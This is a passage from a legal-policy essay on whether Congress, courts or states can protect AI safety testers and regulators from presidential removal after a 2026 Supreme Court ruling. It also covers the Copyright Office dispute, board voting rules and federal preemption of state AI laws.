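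The government says that she is an executive officer. Fritze (2026), in *Library of Congress official Trump tried to fire can keep her job*, reports that it argues she takes part in meetings with foreign governments on copyright, and that Congress may not give its own officers the power to execute laws. Some precedent supports the government. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit described the Library as part of the executive branch when it regulates copyright.

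On 30 June 2026, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left Perlmutter in office while her case continues but said it was not ruling on the merits. By August, each side was claiming support from the June rulings (Moreno 2026, *Trump, Copyright Chief Spar Over Justices' Removal Rulings*). In October, the administration asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her during the lawsuit, arguing that *Cook* did not entitle her to stay (Lidgett 2026, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

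Even a win for Perlmutter would give an AI institute only limited protection. No statute says she can be removed only for cause, and her main argument is that the wrong person fired her. If the Senate confirmed a Librarian who shared the President's views, that Librarian could dismiss her. The Copyright Office also both advises Congress and regulates, which lets the government argue that its head is an executive officer. An institute modeled on the Congressional Budget Office would avoid both weaknesses, because it would not regulate anyone and the President would not choose its director or the director's boss.

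### What such an institute could stop

Suppose Congress creates an Office of AI Evaluation with 150 staff and $100 million a year. The leaders of the two chambers choose its director for a six-year term. The statute requires the office to test frontier models for their ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, report to Congress and publish a summary within 30 days.

Suppose a developer submits a model three weeks before its planned release, and the office finds that it can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The President wants the model released because it would help American companies compete, but he can't dismiss the director or make her change the report. The developer may delay the release anyway, since customers and insurers will read the summary, and anyone the model later harms could use the summary to show that the company had been warned. If the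 Commerce Secretary has the power to block a release, Congress can publicly ask him why he hasn't used it.

But if neither the developer nor the Secretary acts, the office cannot prevent the release. Congress could commit to a quick vote on any model that fails the tests, modeled on the fallback in *Bowsher*. The resolution would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Congress cannot avoid this requirement by letting one chamber block the model, because *Chadha* forbids such vetoes.

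The office would also have trouble with a developer that refused to submit a model. A congressional committee could issue a subpoena, and a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies. That avoids giving the office itself a power to sue, but enforcement could take months. The House has no equivalent law. If it holds a company in contempt and asks for a prosecution, prosecutors who answer to the President decide whether to bring one.

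The office would have still less influence over the government's own AI systems, because the President could deny its staff classified information and tell the Defense Department not to cooperate. It would also depend on Congress for money. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science, had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats on its governing board, but it closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority stopped funding it.

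### Judges outside the ordinary courts

*Slaughter* also leaves open whether Congress can limit the removal of judges on courts outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives ordinary federal judges life tenure. The President may dismiss Tax Court judges, who serve for 15 years, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A federal appeals court, not the President, decides whether to remove judges of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

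A footnote in *Slaughter* is one clue to how far this protection could go. The Supreme Court says Congress could protect justices of the peace in the District of Columbia because they used the District's judicial power, not the President's. That reasoning applies more easily to local and territorial courts than to a national AI court.

An early dispute over radio suggests that Congress could run into difficulty if it let an AI appeals tribunal grant permits too. In 1927 Congress allowed an appeals court in Washington to revise the Federal Radio Commission's licensing decisions. Three years later the Supreme Court refused to review one of the resulting judgments because it thought the lower court had been acting as a superior licensing agency. Judges who weighed a new model's benefits against its dangers would be doing similar work, so the President could claim the right to dismiss them.

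Anthropic's draft requires an ordinary judge's approval to block a model, which protects a developer from a President who wants to punish it. This requirement does not help if the President wants a dangerous model released, because the government would not ask the judge to block it.

### Officials lower down

Congress may have more power to protect people who work under an agency's head from removal. The Supreme Court upheld such protection in 1886 for a naval cadet engineer and in 1988 for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. *Slaughter* did not overrule either decision, but the Congressional Research Service thinks it may have called both into question, along with the protection of civil servants and of the judges who hear cases inside agencies. At argument, the government's lawyer accepted that his reasoning also applies to inferior officers.

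Congress could pass an AI statute that lets the Commerce Secretary dismiss the department's chief model tester only for cause. This would not create the two layers of protection that the Supreme Court struck down in *Free Enterprise Fund*, because the President can fire the Secretary at will.

The tester still could not have the final word on permits. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that a superior must be able to review the decisions of patent judges, who are inferior officers. Congress has a better argument for forbidding the Secretary to rewrite a test report, because the report binds nobody. Under that rule, the Secretary could reject the tester's advice but could not hide it.

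Most of the people who run the tests would be ordinary civil servants. The law that protects them has an exception for jobs that involve making policy, and Gorsuch notes that the government moved tens of thousands more positions into that exception in 2026. Congress could pass a law stating that measuring what a model can do is not making policy. That would stop a President from reclassifying the testers by regulation, but it would not protect them if the courts decided that Article II lets him dismiss civil servants at will.

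### Safeguards that leave the President free to dismiss

Some safeguards do not depend on restricting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A duty to publish test results should therefore survive *Slaughter*. The duty would be more effective if members of the public could sue for a missing report, as they can under the Freedom of Information Act. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court accepted that people may sue when they do not receive information that a statute entitles them to.

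Congress might also require the authority to send its findings directly to Congress without White House review. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS, already reports this way. But the Justice Department has long objected to such requirements as interference with the President's supervision of his subordinates, and *Slaughter* strengthens that objection.

*Notice of a dismissal* is less legally secure. A 2022 law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and abuse inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without notice. That September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and fire them again. An AGI authority could expect the same result. After *Slaughter*, a court might also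 decide that any waiting period restricts removal. Requiring the President to explain a dismissal afterward would be safer, since the official would already be gone, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on that either.

*Senate confirmation* of successors would clearly still be required, because the Constitution provides for it, but it constrains the President less if he can install an acting official in the meantime. The Vacancies Reform Act lets him do this for many vacant posts, usually for up to 210 days and longer while a nomination is pending. Courts have not settled whether the act applies when he created the vacancy by firing someone. The act does not cover members of boards that run independent agencies, so the Senate has more influence over a board than over a single director.

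Congress can increase that influence by splitting control over decisions. Suppose a licensing board has five seats, three of them for the President's party, and needs four votes to issue a permit. If the President fires the other two members, the remaining three cannot issue any permits until the Senate confirms somebody. But if the statute required four fifths of the members then in office, those three could issue permits on their own, so Congress should base the threshold on the total number of seats.

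The effect also depends on what happens when the board cannot act. If companies need a permit to release a model, an empty board stops every release, so the President and the industry both have reason to accept nominees the Senate likes. If companies may go ahead unless the board objects, the President can deregulate AI by firing board members. Under a permit requirement, the board would also need an emergency procedure, since the Congressional Research Service warns that voting rules of this kind can leave an agency slow or unable to act.

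These voting rules probably survive *Slaughter*, because the President can still dismiss any member at any time. Developers or the government might challenge a rule that effectively gave the other party a veto, and no court has yet applied *Slaughter* to one. Congress could also require two department heads to agree before the government approved a dangerous model. That would be valid but weak, since the President can fire both. Congress could not require approval from one of its own committees, because of *Chadha*.

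### State bodies

Article II concerns only the federal executive, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own AI regulators from removal. State constitutions govern that question, and some allow regulators much more independence. California's governor appoints the members of its Public Utilities Commission but cannot fire them, because the state constitution requires a two-thirds vote of each legislative chamber to remove them. The Illinois constitution lets the governor remove his appointees only for incompetence, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

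Recent state proposals have relied more on private inspectors than on powerful commissions. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have private organizations certify AI models. The original version had the attorney general approve these organizations and gave developers of certified models a defense against some injury claims. A later version proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety to approve the organizations instead. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called for a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way for the public to report misconduct. Illinois' SB 315 (2026) seems to take a similar approach, with outside audits of large developers.

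None of these measures would amount to a state version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A state that wanted one could probably require developers to get a permit before selling frontier models to its residents, which would affect developers everywhere if the state were as large as California. But the state could not regulate the federal government's own AI projects.

A greater danger to state bodies is preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state AI rules by statute, but a President cannot do so by order alone. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. On 1 July 2026, two days after *Slaughter*, the FTC proposed a policy statement treating laws such as Colorado's AI Act as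 preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

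Political pressure can also work without a lawsuit. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

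Federal legislation could do more damage to state AI bodies than any of these moves. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would cover much of what the California and Illinois measures aim to do, although California could argue that AB 1405 regulates auditors, not developers. On 19 November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet public. The change fits the new Democratic majorities in Congress, but Trump could veto the bill.

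The industry objects to state AI rules partly because there are so many of them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its chief executive argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small companies, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But he opposes a separate proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

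Trahan's approach would require someone to decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard. The original version of SB 813, for example, encouraged safety certification but also made some developers harder to sue. If Congress gave the decision to a federal agency, people whom the President can fire would choose which state AI laws survived. Congress could avoid this by leaving the decision to the courts.
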